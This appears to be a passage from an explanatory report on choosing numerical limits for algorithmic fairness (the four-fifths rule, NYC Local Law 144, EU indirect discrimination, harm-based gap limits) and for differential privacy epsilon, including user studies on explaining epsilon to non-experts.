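The US government has largely abandoned the four-fifths rule since 2025, but Congress has not changed Title VII. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

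On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for a disparity will make decisions based on race to avoid it. In its view, disparate impact can be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

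This argument applies more strongly to software that uses 0.8 as a pass mark than to the 1978 rule. An employer that adjusts its model until the ratio reaches 0.8 is doing what the Office objects to, whereas the Guidelines let an employer keep a procedure with a large disparity if the employer can validate the procedure. The Office also regards race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, even choosing between two models that ignore race could be unlawful if the aim was to narrow a racial gap.

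Other agencies have acted on the opinion or on related orders. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in July 2026. The Labor Department rescinded its rules for federal contractors, including its copy of the Guidelines, effective October 26. The EEOC has its own copy, which covers private employers, although HR Daily Advisor described the Labor Department's copy as the only one in federal regulations. Two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office even renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirement until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

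The EEOC intends to remove its copy too. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. The agency's agenda, as summarized by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, projected action for November 2026. The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

The four-fifths rule therefore remains in the regulations, but the agency responsible for it has stopped investigating such cases. Crowell & Moring note that employees can still sue under Title VII because the opinion does not have the force of law. Title VII contains no numerical limit, so if the EEOC completes the rescission, courts will still have to decide how large a disparity must be to support a claim.

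### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to publish ratios but sets no minimum for them. An employer that relies substantially on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the selection rate by the highest category's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. The law does not require the employer to stop using the tool, whatever the ratios are. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids very noisy ratios but omits the smallest groups.

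If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity in whom the employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 12 applicants are 10 men and 2 women. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only those 12, the selection rates are 10% for men and 2% for women, and the ratio is 0.2.

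Publishing audit reports puts pressure only on the employers that publish them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because they may not use the kind of tool the law covers, or may judge that their tool falls outside its definition.

EU law sets no fixed number either. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable disparity,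 but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. It left the decision to the British courts.

The ratio in that case was 0.89, so the rule would have passed the four-fifths test while failing a five-point limit. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men did not qualify for protection, and the ratio of those shares is 0.73.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that European judges decide such cases in context and that a fixed threshold in software would replace their judgment. The authors propose that organisations give courts a standard statistic, "conditional demographic disparity", and let the courts decide whether it is too large. The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. In the lending example, group B makes up 58% of rejected applicants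 and 40% of approved ones. The lender would repeat the comparison among applicants with, for example, similar incomes, to see whether income explains the gap. This gives the court better evidence, but an engineer who has to release a model before a court reviews it still needs a numerical limit.

### Deriving a limit from harm

A lender can instead start from the number of people a gap harms. If the true positive rate in group B is Δ below that in group A, the number of additional repayers whom the lender wrongly rejects is

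Δ × (number of repayers in group B)

With 300 repayers in group B, a five-point gap means 15 people a year. If the lender and its applicants agree that they can accept at most six, the limit is 6/300, or two points. This method protects small groups least. For a group with only 30 repayers, the same limit of six people would allow a gap of 20 points, so the lender would also need a maximum percentage.

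The lender can also compare the cost of each error. Suppose its engineers offer six versions of a model, none of which uses group membership. All six give the same results for group A, including a true positive rate of 80%, but they differ for group B. The lender earns $400 on a loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on a default. An applicant who would have repaid but is turned away pays $1,500 more to borrow elsewhere, and a borrower who defaults loses $1,000 in fees and future credit. The last three columns show each version's total gain or loss compared with the first, depending on whose costs the lender counts.

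| Gap in true positive rates | Repayers approved in B | Defaulters approved in B | Lender only | Lender and repayers | Lender, repayers and defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 210 | 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 8 points | 216 | 103 | −$3,600 | +$5,400 | +$2,400 |
| 6 points | 222 | 107 | −$9,200 | +$8,800 | +$1,800 |
| 4 points | 228 | 112 | −$16,800 | +$10,200 | −$1,800 |
| 2 points | 234 | 120 | −$30,400 | +$5,600 | −$14,400 |
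| 0 points | 240 | 132 | −$52,000 | −$7,000 | −$39,000 |

If only the lender's money counts, the best version has a ten-point gap. Counting the repayers' losses as well reduces the best version's gap to four points, and adding the defaulters' losses raises it to eight. The lender can defend any of these gaps as a limit, but it has to say whose losses it counted. An applicant can then dispute a specific figure, such as the $1,500.

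The calculation gives no weight to equality itself, so the gap shrinks only as a side effect. It supports approving more repayers because rejection costs them money, and it would support the same change in group A if that cost as little. Someone who regards the disparity as an injustice in itself would have to add a weight for it, like λ in metric elicitation, or count losses in the disadvantaged group more heavily.

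Sampling error affects this limit as well. If the lender sets the limit at four points and measures the gap on one year's repayers, 600 in group A and 300 in group B, the 95% confidence interval extends almost six points either side of the estimate. Measuring the gap to within two points would take more than eight years of applicants, even if the lender could find out which of the people it rejected would have repaid.

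## How can a tolerance for privacy risk be turned into an epsilon?

The lender could derive a disparity limit from the number of people a gap would harm. It can also derive an epsilon from harm, but it first has to convert ε into something people have opinions about. Few customers could say whether they accept ε = 1, but more could say whether they would mind a stranger becoming 73% sure of something about them.

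### From epsilon to a probability

Suppose an outsider wants to find out whether the lender used a particular person's record in its published figures. Before reading the figures, the outsider thinks this has probability q, which corresponds to odds of q / (1 − q). A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the figures multiply these odds by a ratio: the probability of publishing those figures with the person's record, divided by the probability of publishing them without it. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so the outsider's probability can rise to at most

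q × e^ε / (1 − q + q × e^ε)

| ε | Odds rise by a factor of at most | Ceiling from 50% | Ceiling from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 3, an outsider who starts out undecided about whether a person is in the data may become almost certain that they are, while one who starts at 1% will still think the person is probably not in it. The second outsider can reach 50% only if ε is at least 4.6.

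These percentages are ceilings for the worst case, in which an outsider knows every other record and the published figure is the most revealing one possible. For example, the lender might publish its count of 140 bad loans in group B with Laplace noise at ε = 1. An outsider knows that a certain person defaulted on a loan somewhere, sees a 50% chance that it was with this lender, and knows that the lender has exactly 139 other bad loans in the group. The outsider's best strategy is to guess that the loan was with this lender if the published figure is above 139.5, and that it wasn't otherwise. This strategy is right 70% of the time, close to the ceiling.

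Real outsiders rarely know so much. If this outsider could estimate the number of other bad loans only to within a standard deviation of ten, the guess would be right about 52% of the time even if the lender published the exact count. In that case, only the outsider's ignorance protects the person, and the outsider may later learn more.

The law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for privacy risk. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, include a test of whether a release leads to a "significantly different" belief about a person. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out that the draft does not mention differential privacy, and they know of no data protection authority that has set values for ε. They think that whether a rise from 1% to 2.7% is significant depends on what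 is at stake.

### A cap on identification

Lee and Clifton (2011) begin with a limit on the probability that an outsider identifies somebody. *Understanding ε for Differential Privacy in Differencing Attack Scenarios* (Ashena, Dell'Aglio and Bernstein, 2021) explains that the outsider in this set-up knows everything about everyone in the data except one yes-or-no secret, and that exactly one person's secret differs from all the others. A breach occurs if the outsider can identify that person with a probability above the limit.

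Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers, of whom one has defaulted. It publishes the total debt of the 99 others, with Laplace noise scaled to the largest debt a borrower can have. Replacing one suspect with another changes the total by at most that amount, so the published figure can favour one suspect over another by a factor of at most e^ε. If the outsider suspected all 100 equally at first, the probability for any one of them is now at most

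e^ε / (e^ε + 99)

If the lender wants to keep this below 10%, e^ε can be at most 11, and ε at most 2.4. With 1,000 borrowers, the same limit would allow an ε of 4.7, because the initial suspicion of each person is lower.

This calculation assumes the outsider initially considers every borrower equally likely to be the defaulter. If the outsider already considered one borrower 5% likely to be the defaulter, the probability could reach 37% at ε = 2.4. Ashena and colleagues also object that an owner who knows the full data is not public may dismiss attacks that rely on knowing it as unrealistic, and overlook attacks that require less knowledge. Their method limits the success of one of these less demanding attacks, and they found that some epsilons from earlier methods gave too little protection against it.

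### A price for the added risk

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, ask how much a study would have to pay its participants for the extra risk. Let E be the loss a person should expect if the study goes ahead without their data, meaning the cost of some harm multiplied by the chance that it happens anyway. If the person takes part, the expected loss is at most e^ε × E, because the guarantee limits how much more likely any outcome can become. Compensation of (e^ε − 1) × E is therefore enough. With N participants and a budget of B, the study can go ahead only if

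N × (e^ε − 1) × E ≤ B

This condition alone would favour a tiny ε, but a smaller ε means more noise, and the study then needs more people to reach the same accuracy. To estimate a proportion to within T with a failure rate of at most α, Hsu and colleagues require

2 × e^(−NT²/12) + e^(−TNε/2) ≤ α

The first term covers the risk of an unrepresentative sample, and the second covers the risk of unusually large noise.

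In Hsu and colleagues' first example, an analyst with $30,000 wants to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. About 20,000 participants (N) and an ε of 0.0083 are enough if E is at most $182. If the study is about smoking, participants may fear that their health insurer will find out and charge them $1,274 more a year. Hsu and colleagues assume a 20% chance that the insurer finds out anyway, so E is about $255. Compensating participants at this ε would cost roughly $42,000, and no other choice of ε and N meets both the accuracy target and the budget, so the study is not feasible.

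In a second example, a study with a budget of $2 million answers 10,000 questions about people's film ratings, with an accepted error of 20 percentage points. A US law sets damages of at least $2,500 for disclosing video rentals, and the assumed chance of disclosure without the study is 1 in 10,000, so E is $0.25. The conditions then allow ε = 2.3, with 870,000 participants who each receive about $2.20.

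At ε = 2.3, e^ε is about 10, so a participant's chance of disclosure may rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The payment covers the average added loss, but people whose ratings leak lose $2,500 after being paid $2.20, so anyone averse to risk would ask for more.

The lender could rearrange the formula and set ε = ln(1 + payment / E). If a customer's expected loss E is $20 and the lender offers $5, ε is 0.22. If it offers $20, ε rises to 0.69. A richer lender can therefore justify weaker privacy for the same customers. The model also assumes that people can decline to take part, but a borrower who wants to stay out of the lender's data may have to go without a loan.

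### Limits on how far a belief may move

The remaining two methods directly limit how much an outsider's belief can change. Pathiraja and Reiter describe the first, which comes from Kazan and Reiter (2024). An organisation states how far the outsider's probability may rise from each possible starting value, then uses the smallest ε that any of these limits requires.

The factor of e^ε in the risk table applies when the outsider wants to know whether the lender used somebody's record. If the outsider already knows that the person is a customer and wants to know whether they defaulted, the general limit is e^(2ε), because changing a record counts as one removal and one addition. The odds can move that far in practice if the lender publishes noisy counts of both defaulters and repayers. A high count of defaulters and a low count of repayers would each point towards default, and their effects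 on the odds multiply.

Suppose the lender would let an outsider's estimate of the probability of default rise from 1% to 5%, or from 50% to 60%. The first change multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.5. These limit ε to ½ ln 5.2 = 0.83 and ½ ln 1.5 = 0.20, so the lender has to use 0.20 to stay within both limits.

Pathiraja and Reiter compare the outsider's belief with a different baseline, namely what the outsider would believe after a release that left this person out. The comparison removes whatever the figures reveal about people in general, such as the link between smoking and lung disease. Their measure is an odds ratio: the odds that a person has some sensitive trait if they are in the data, divided by the odds if they are not. The organisation states how much a release may multiply this ratio, depending on its value P beforehand, and they call the full set of limits an "odds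 risk profile". Their example is

B = min(10, 12 − 10P) if P is at most 1, and B = min(5, 2P) if P is above 1

where B is the largest acceptable increase. The release can multiply the ratio by at most e^(2ε), so each limit requires ε ≤ ½ ln B.

| P before the release | Largest increase, B | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.151 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.693 |
| 800 | 5 | 0.805 |

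They apply the profile to a study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants. About half of the participants have the disease, compared with about one in 800 people in the population. An outsider who knows both rates puts the probability of disease at 50% for a participant and 0.125% for anyone else, so P is about 800 and ε can be as high as 0.805. An outsider who doesn't know how rare the disease is might assume 50% in both cases. P is then 1, the odds ratio can at most double, and ε can be at most 0.347. The organisation cannot know which outsiders it will face, so it has to use 0.347.

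Pathiraja and Reiter suggest rounding this to 0.35 or 0.30. Only 0.30 fits the profile, because at 0.35 the ratio could rise by a factor of 2.01. Using e^ε as the limit instead of e^(2ε) would be a more serious mistake, since it would give ε = ln 2 = 0.693 and the ratio could then quadruple. For a single noisy count of people with the disease, however, e^ε is the correct limit and 0.693 would be small enough, because changing one participant's diagnosis changes the count by only 1.

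Most of the profile does not affect the result, because the organisation uses the smallest ε, which is determined by the limit of 2 at P = 1. Raising the limit of 10 to 50, for example, would change nothing. The profile also does not cover the largest disclosure in the example. Because the study's design is public, learning that somebody took part raises the probability that they have Crohn's disease from 0.125% to 50%. At ε = 0.347, the published results can then raise that probability to at most 67%.

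In these examples, the four methods give epsilons from 0.0083 to 4.7, so the lender has to record the question it asked as well as the answer. Its customers also have to understand that question, and whether they do depends on how someone explains it.

### What epsilon leaves out

A lender that arrives at ε = 0.35 has not yet specified its guarantee. Near and Darais address this problem in NIST SP 800-226, a set of guidelines finalised in March 2025. According to Brännvall and colleagues' summary, the guidelines offer only rough starting points for choosing ε. An ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection, and values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but those near 20 do not always give meaningful protection.

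Much depends on the privacy unit, because a guarantee for single payments does little to protect a borrower's whole history. In the draft guidelines, Near and Darais suggest a test for whether a unit is large enough. The lender writes down two situations that an outsider should not be able to tell apart, such as "paid on time all year" and "missed six payments", and checks whether the corresponding databases are neighbours. If the guarantee covers single payments at ε = 0.35, these two databases are six steps apart, so the effective ε is 2.1, which allows the odds to rise eightfold. The lender could instead limit how many payments it counts for each borrower and scale the noise to that limit.

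A small ε may also result from a large δ. Some variants of differential privacy use other parameters, which organisations convert into ε and δ so that people can compare guarantees. In an example from Near and Darais, a guarantee of ρ = 0.1 under one such variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy, converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰, although the noise is the same. With δ = 10⁻⁵, which they usually recommend for conversions, ε is about 2.2. They advise organisations to publish the original parameters too, so that others can redo the conversion.

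Epsilons add up, so if the lender publishes annual figures at ε = 0.35, a customer of ten years has a total ε of 3.5. An outsider who began 50% sure of something about that customer could then become at most 97% sure, up from 59% after one year. The guarantee does not cover exact figures from the same data, so noise in one table does not protect people if the lender prints the true numbers in another.

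The definition of neighbouring databases matters when someone uses an ε from one setting in another. Hsu and colleagues assume that one record replaces another, while Pathiraja and Reiter add or remove a record. If an analyst entered the ε of 2.3 from the film study in software that uses the second definition, the guarantee under Hsu and colleagues' definition could be as weak as 4.6. The chance of disclosure might then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The analyst would have to enter 1.15 to be sure of keeping the original guarantee.

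The same ε can also protect against different people, depending on where the noise is added. The risk table covers the lender's own staff only if the noise is local. Besides local and central noise, *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists distributed noise, in which several parties share the work so that none of them has to hold all the true data.

Finally, the guarantee concerns one person's data at a time. Brännvall and colleagues note that relatives' data can still reveal information about a person the guarantee covers. For example, if a couple fell behind on their payments together, removing one partner's record still leaves the other's.

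### Ceilings and measured attacks

An organisation can also attack its own release and measure what it finds. In a membership inference attack, the tester guesses which records a developer used to train a model. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the success of every such attack:

share of training records flagged ≤ e^ε × share of other records wrongly flagged

The measured success of an attack therefore implies a minimum value for ε. Brännvall and colleagues report the following results, from their own work on an image benchmark and from another group's research. Reference models are extra models that the tester trains to learn how a model behaves on records that were or were not in its training data.

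| Attack | Training records flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Implied ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image benchmark, 64 reference models | 12.9% | 1% | 2.6 |
| Same benchmark, 8 reference models and a less reliable calculation | 2.7% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Other research, average over all records | 4% | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Same research, most exposed record | 99.9% | 0.1% | 6.9 |

In the first two rows, the same kind of model looks much safer when the attack uses less computation. In the last two, an average obscures the fact that the attack identifies one person almost every time. Even a good attack needs a large sample. Brännvall and colleagues calculate that a test on 1,000 training records, with one false alarm per thousand, cannot reliably detect a leak that affects fewer than about seven of those records.

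The guarantee gives an upper limit on what a release reveals and the attack gives a lower one, and the two can be far apart. The standard way to train a model with differential privacy adds noise at every step, and its ε is calculated as if an attacker sees the model after each step. Most attackers see only the finished model, which may reveal much less, though nobody can say in general how much less.

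Ashena and colleagues' differencing attack shows the gap for simple statistics. They imagine a television company whose data include only one English-speaking woman in Austria, Alice. An employee asks how many women watch a conservative news channel, then repeats the question but excludes English speakers in Austria. Without noise, the difference between the answers reveals whether Alice watches the channel. If the company adds Laplace noise and divides ε equally between the two questions, the employee's best guess is right 56% of the time at ε = 1, 68% at ε = 3 and 91% at ε = 10, assuming the employee initially considers both possibilities equally likely. These rates are all well below the ceilings in the risk table, but 91% is still a high risk for Alice.

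### Does an epsilon near 10 mean anything?

Specialists disagree about which values of ε are acceptable. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), one expert said that there is "basically no privacy" when ε is above 10, while another would accept up to 20 for data with many variables. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) notes that perfect indistinguishability requires ε = 0, and reports that the inventors of differential privacy regard values up to 1 as safe.

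Cyffers (2025) defends larger values of ε with an example in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*. In the coin-flip survey, a customer gives the true answer 75% of the time, and ε is about 1.1. Suppose people instead report their favourite of 3,790 emoji, and software replaces some answers with a random emoji. Returning the true answer 75% of the time then requires an ε of 9.33, while an ε of 1.1 would make 99.92% of the answers wrong. Someone who sees an answer can be 75% sure of it in both surveys, although the second ε looks alarming.

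The example works only for an observer who starts with no idea of the answer. If the observer knows that somebody's favourite is one of two emoji and sees one of those two, the odds in its favour are more than 11,000 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the coin-flip survey. The larger ε does mean less protection against people who already know something, and they are often the people most worth worrying about.

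A more practical defence of large epsilons is that small ones can make a system useless. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) uses ε ≈ 13.4 for a model trained on health data, and reports that an ε below 1 typically reduces such models to random guessing. The paper also cites other large deployments, including the 2020 US census, but such comparisons mean little unless the privacy units match. The poor performance at low epsilons shows that a strong guarantee can make a model much less accurate, but it is not evidence that a weak guarantee protects patients. At 13.4, the guarantee allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of about 660,000. If the model is safe, it must be because attackers are limited in what they can see or do, and the developers would have to demonstrate those limits separately.

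*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar position from a panel of 13 experts. After three rounds of anonymous scoring, the panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure for synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) unless it is close to 0, and that organisations using larger values should test the data as if they had not used differential privacy. The organisers recruited panellists mainly through one journal and one conference on data privacy, so a panel of differential privacy researchers might have voted differently.

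Tests still require someone to choose a number, and the same panel could not say whether 0.2 was a suitable threshold for its own measure of membership attacks. Older methods have this problem too. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) cites official guidelines that set the smallest group a published table may describe at anywhere from 3 to 30 people. It also reports no known malicious attacks on anonymised data, so there is no record of real harm on which to base a threshold. This supports Cyffers's main argument, that the difficulty is in estimating privacy risk, not in ε. Cyffers also warns that treating ε as a score to minimise encourages tricks, such as training a model on "public" data that overlap with the private data and counting only the private part towards ε.

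Whether an ε of 10 protects anyone depends heavily on how the lender divides it among the figures it publishes. Suppose the lender uses the full ε on the count of bad loans in group B. The noise is then so small that rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number gives the true count 99.3% of the time, and an outsider who knows about the other 139 loans can almost always tell whether the remaining one is bad. Suppose instead that the lender publishes 100 different counts at ε = 0.1 each, for which it would still report ε = 10. If a fact about a customer affects only one count, an outsider who starts out 50% sure of it can become at most 52.5% sure. Even if the customer's record affects all 100 counts and the outsider knows every other record, combining the counts lets the outsider correctly tell whether the customer is in the data only about 69% of the time, because the noise in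 different counts partly cancels the evidence.

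## Do people understand epsilon when it is explained to them?

The lender's customers can say how much privacy risk they would accept only if they understand what the lender is offering. Several research groups have tested explanations of differential privacy on people without training in it. Most measured whether people understood the explanation and would share their data, which is easier to test than how much risk they would accept.

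### Odds, pictures and sample reports

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, asked 963 people in the US to imagine working for a company that surveys its staff on whether they feel adequately supported by their manager. In this scenario, they want to answer "no" but fear that the manager will retaliate. The manager will see only the number of "no" answers, with Laplace noise added. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that the manager knows everyone else will answer "yes" and considers this employee equally likely to answer either way.

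The researchers wrote three explanations of epsilon. The first gives the odds in words. For ε = 0.5, employees read, in essence, that if they don't take part in the survey, 39 of 100 possible reports would lead their manager to believe they answered "no", and if they do, 61 would. The second adds a picture with 100 icons for each choice, coloured to match the odds. The third replaces the odds with five sample reports for each choice and a warning that the noisy counts may be fractional or negative.

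| ε | Reports pointing to "no" if you stay out | Reports pointing to "no" if you take part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 39 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| 2 | 18 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| 4 | 7 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Each respondent saw one explanation and one value of epsilon, except those in two comparison groups. One group read about the survey with no privacy protection, and the other read a general description of differential privacy that left out epsilon.

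Nanayakkara and colleagues measured comprehension, the feeling of having understood, and self-efficacy, meaning whether people felt they had enough information and were confident in deciding. They also asked whether people would share their data. The comprehension test had two true-or-false questions. The first was whether the manager is more likely to suspect a "no" from someone who gave that answer than from someone who did not, and the second was whether the manager is more than twice as likely to. At ε = 0.5 the correct answer to the second question is "false", because 61 is only 1.6 times 39.

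The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Odds in words | Odds with picture | Sample reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | No protection | no clear effect | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Feeling of having understood | No epsilon | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Enough information to decide | No epsilon | 1.8 | 1.7 | no clear effect |
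| Confidence in deciding | No epsilon | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Willingness to share | No epsilon | over 2 | nearly 2 | nearly 4 |

Comprehension was much better when people were given the odds in words (odds ratio 4.7) or with a picture (7.6) than when they saw sample reports. If 30% of the people who saw sample reports reached a given score, these ratios imply that about 67% of those given the odds in words and 76% of those given the odds with a picture would reach it.

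Sample reports produced the worst comprehension and the most sharing, so a company that chose the explanation that got the most people to share would choose the least understood one. But the samples themselves may explain the low scores. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, while taking part raises the true count by only 1. With five reports for each choice, the average count would be higher for not taking part more than a quarter of the time. Everyone with the same epsilon saw the same ten numbers, so an unlucky draw could have misled even careful readers.

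Respondents did become less willing to share as epsilon rose. Each extra unit lowered the odds of sharing by 19%, so the odds were 56% lower at ε = 4 than at ε = 0.1. If 70% of people would share at 0.1, about 51% would still share at 4, although the manager would then guess correctly 93 times out of 100 instead of 52. Some respondents had reasons to share that were unrelated to risk. Half of the versions made the survey compulsory, so keeping the secret meant lying, and some people refused to lie under any circumstances. Others wanted to improve conditions for their colleagues.

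This is the best evidence so far that people without training can respond sensibly to epsilon. However, it comes from comparing groups. No participant saw two values of epsilon and said which one went too far, so we do not know whether individuals have a stable limit.

The odds wording also leaves out how sure the manager becomes. At ε = 0.1, 52 of 100 reports lead the manager to "believe" that the employee answered "no", but no report can make the manager more than 52.5% sure. At ε = 4, a report can make the manager 98% sure. An employee who fears retaliation would probably care about this difference.

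Respondents who were better with numbers understood the explanations better. Nanayakkara and colleagues note a similar finding in earlier work by Franzen and colleagues, who borrowed formats from medical risk communication. Franzen's group compared the risk of sharing data with the risk if nobody collected data, while Nanayakkara's group compared it with the risk if the survey goes ahead without that one person, which is closer to the choice people usually have.

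### People who have already decided

A clear explanation can still make no difference to what people do. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, asked people for their browsing history and let them believe that the request was real. Software would supposedly record which of 200 websites they had visited and randomly change some of the answers before the researchers saw them. Fewer than a quarter of participants changed their minds after reading about this protection. Many had decided based on whether they trusted the researchers or felt they had nothing to hide. Participants also overestimated how well they understood the method, and a surprising number thought that it protected them only from hackers.

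These results seem to contradict those of the workplace survey, perhaps because the situations were different. Nanayakkara and colleagues described a specific harm, and more than three quarters of their respondents said it concerned them. With browsing history, it is not obvious who would misuse the data. Odds may matter to people only once they have a particular harm in mind. To confirm this, a study would have to vary the harm while keeping the explanation the same.

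The browsing study described the protection by the share of answers that the software changes, which sounds easier to understand than epsilon:

| Answers changed | ε for the whole list |
|---|---|
| 1% | 920 |
| 25% | 220 |
| 49% | 9 |

At 49%, every answer is close to a coin flip, but epsilon is still 9 because the small leaks from 200 answers add up. If an observer knows that a list belongs to one of two people, who differ on all 200 websites, the observer would pick the right person only about 61% of the time at 49%, but would almost never be wrong at 25%. Changing 25% of the answers therefore gives practically no protection against this observer. A reader might reasonably think it gives about half as much protection as changing 49%, so a familiar unit can mislead people as badly as an unfamiliar one.

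### Metaphors and lists of who can see the data

Another approach is to leave epsilon out and convey the general idea. Karegar, Alaqra and Fischer-Hübner (2022), in *Exploring User-Suitable Metaphors for Differentially Private Data Analyses*, interviewed 30 people in Europe about an app that estimates stress from selfies. Depending on the version, participants saw a pixelated picture, a spinner that decides whether the app sends a true answer, a blend of many pixelated faces, or a brain with some connections greyed out.

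Most participants understood that more noise means more privacy and less accuracy. But the metaphors also gave some participants false ideas. Some who saw pixelated pictures thought an expert could remove the noise, or that the method was a kind of encryption. Some who saw the blended faces thought blending was enough protection. One said the picture was safe because "it's not linked to any specific person". People who believe this would be unprepared for the subtraction attack that differential privacy is meant to prevent.

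Ten of the participants saw both the pixelated picture and the spinner, which were used to describe the same kind of protection. All ten preferred the spinner setting that was less likely to reveal a true answer, but their preferences with the picture ranged from no noise to a lot. If the lender had asked them how much noise they wanted, the answer would have depended on which image it used.

People may do better with a plain list of who could see their data. In *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024), 698 people considered giving their medical records to a non-profit organisation. Some explanations included a label with a row each for hackers, police with a court order, the organisation's employees, its partner organisations and readers of published charts. For local noise, the label lists all five as unable to see a person's information. For central noise, it lists only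 the readers of published charts as unable to see it.

People who saw a label gave about one more correct answer to five true-or-false questions about the same five risks than people who read an existing text explanation. The label contained the answers, so this is partly a test of reading, but the text also contained some of them, and a diagram the researchers had tried earlier did much worse. Two of the four people who saw the version of the diagram for central noise said its "privacy barrier" would stop hackers, although it showed the hackers on the same side of the barrier as the data.

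People gave about 1.2 fewer correct answers about local noise than about central noise. Since the correct answer for local noise was always that the data were protected, they must have underestimated the protection. They were still more willing to share their data under local noise. None of the explanations had a clear effect on sharing, and how well people thought they understood was almost unrelated to how well they answered.

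Whether the label is true also depends on epsilon, which is not included on it. Smart and colleagues assumed strong noise and acknowledge that they present the protection as all or nothing. If software changed only 1% of the answers, as in one version of the browsing study, the promise that hackers "will not be able to see your information" would be false.

### Choosing from examples

Perhaps people can choose a level of protection if they see its effect on their own data. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, gave 721 people a slider with five positions. Each position showed a message about a health matter, either the original or a version rewritten by software that adds noise to the wording. The researchers used four rewriting methods and set the positions so that the text at any given position was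 about equally similar to the original under all four.

Participants tended to choose less privacy when a method produced clumsy or incoherent sentences, even though the instructions explained that rewriting would affect only the copy the company stored, not the quality of the reply they received. They may have disliked the idea of sending nonsense, or they may have taken good writing as a sign that the software worked.

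A slider position also doesn't translate into a particular epsilon. The most private position corresponds to an epsilon of 1.6 with one method and 300 with another. Part of the difference comes from the privacy unit, since the 1.6 applies to a single word and the 300 to the whole message. But the researchers matched the positions by similarity of meaning, not by what an attacker could learn, so two people who chose the same position did not accept the same risk.

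*Understanding People's Personalized and Contextual Choices of Differential Privacy* (2025) surveyed only 23 people and found that the balance they chose between privacy and useful data varied with context, including the type of app and who would receive the information. A lender therefore cannot assume that the balance people choose for a health app would also suit its borrowers.

### A privacy label

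*We Need a Standard* interviewed 12 specialists to help design a standard label for systems that use differential privacy, similar to the nutrition label on food. Ten gave a view on whether the label should show epsilon to the general public. Four considered epsilon very important for the public, four considered it somewhat important, and two considered it unimportant because it is too technical.

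Even those in favour disagreed about how to show epsilon. Some wanted the number, others an explanation in words, and one suggested grades like the energy ratings on household appliances. Grades would be the easiest to read, but someone has to decide where each grade begins. One specialist described values from 1 to 10 as medium privacy, while five considered values up to 4 common or ideal, so a system with an epsilon of 8 could get a respectable grade from the first and a poor one from the others. Another specialist feared that people would compare the numbers of different systems and draw the wrong conclusions, which is likely if one number covers all of a person's data and the other covers only a single day of it.

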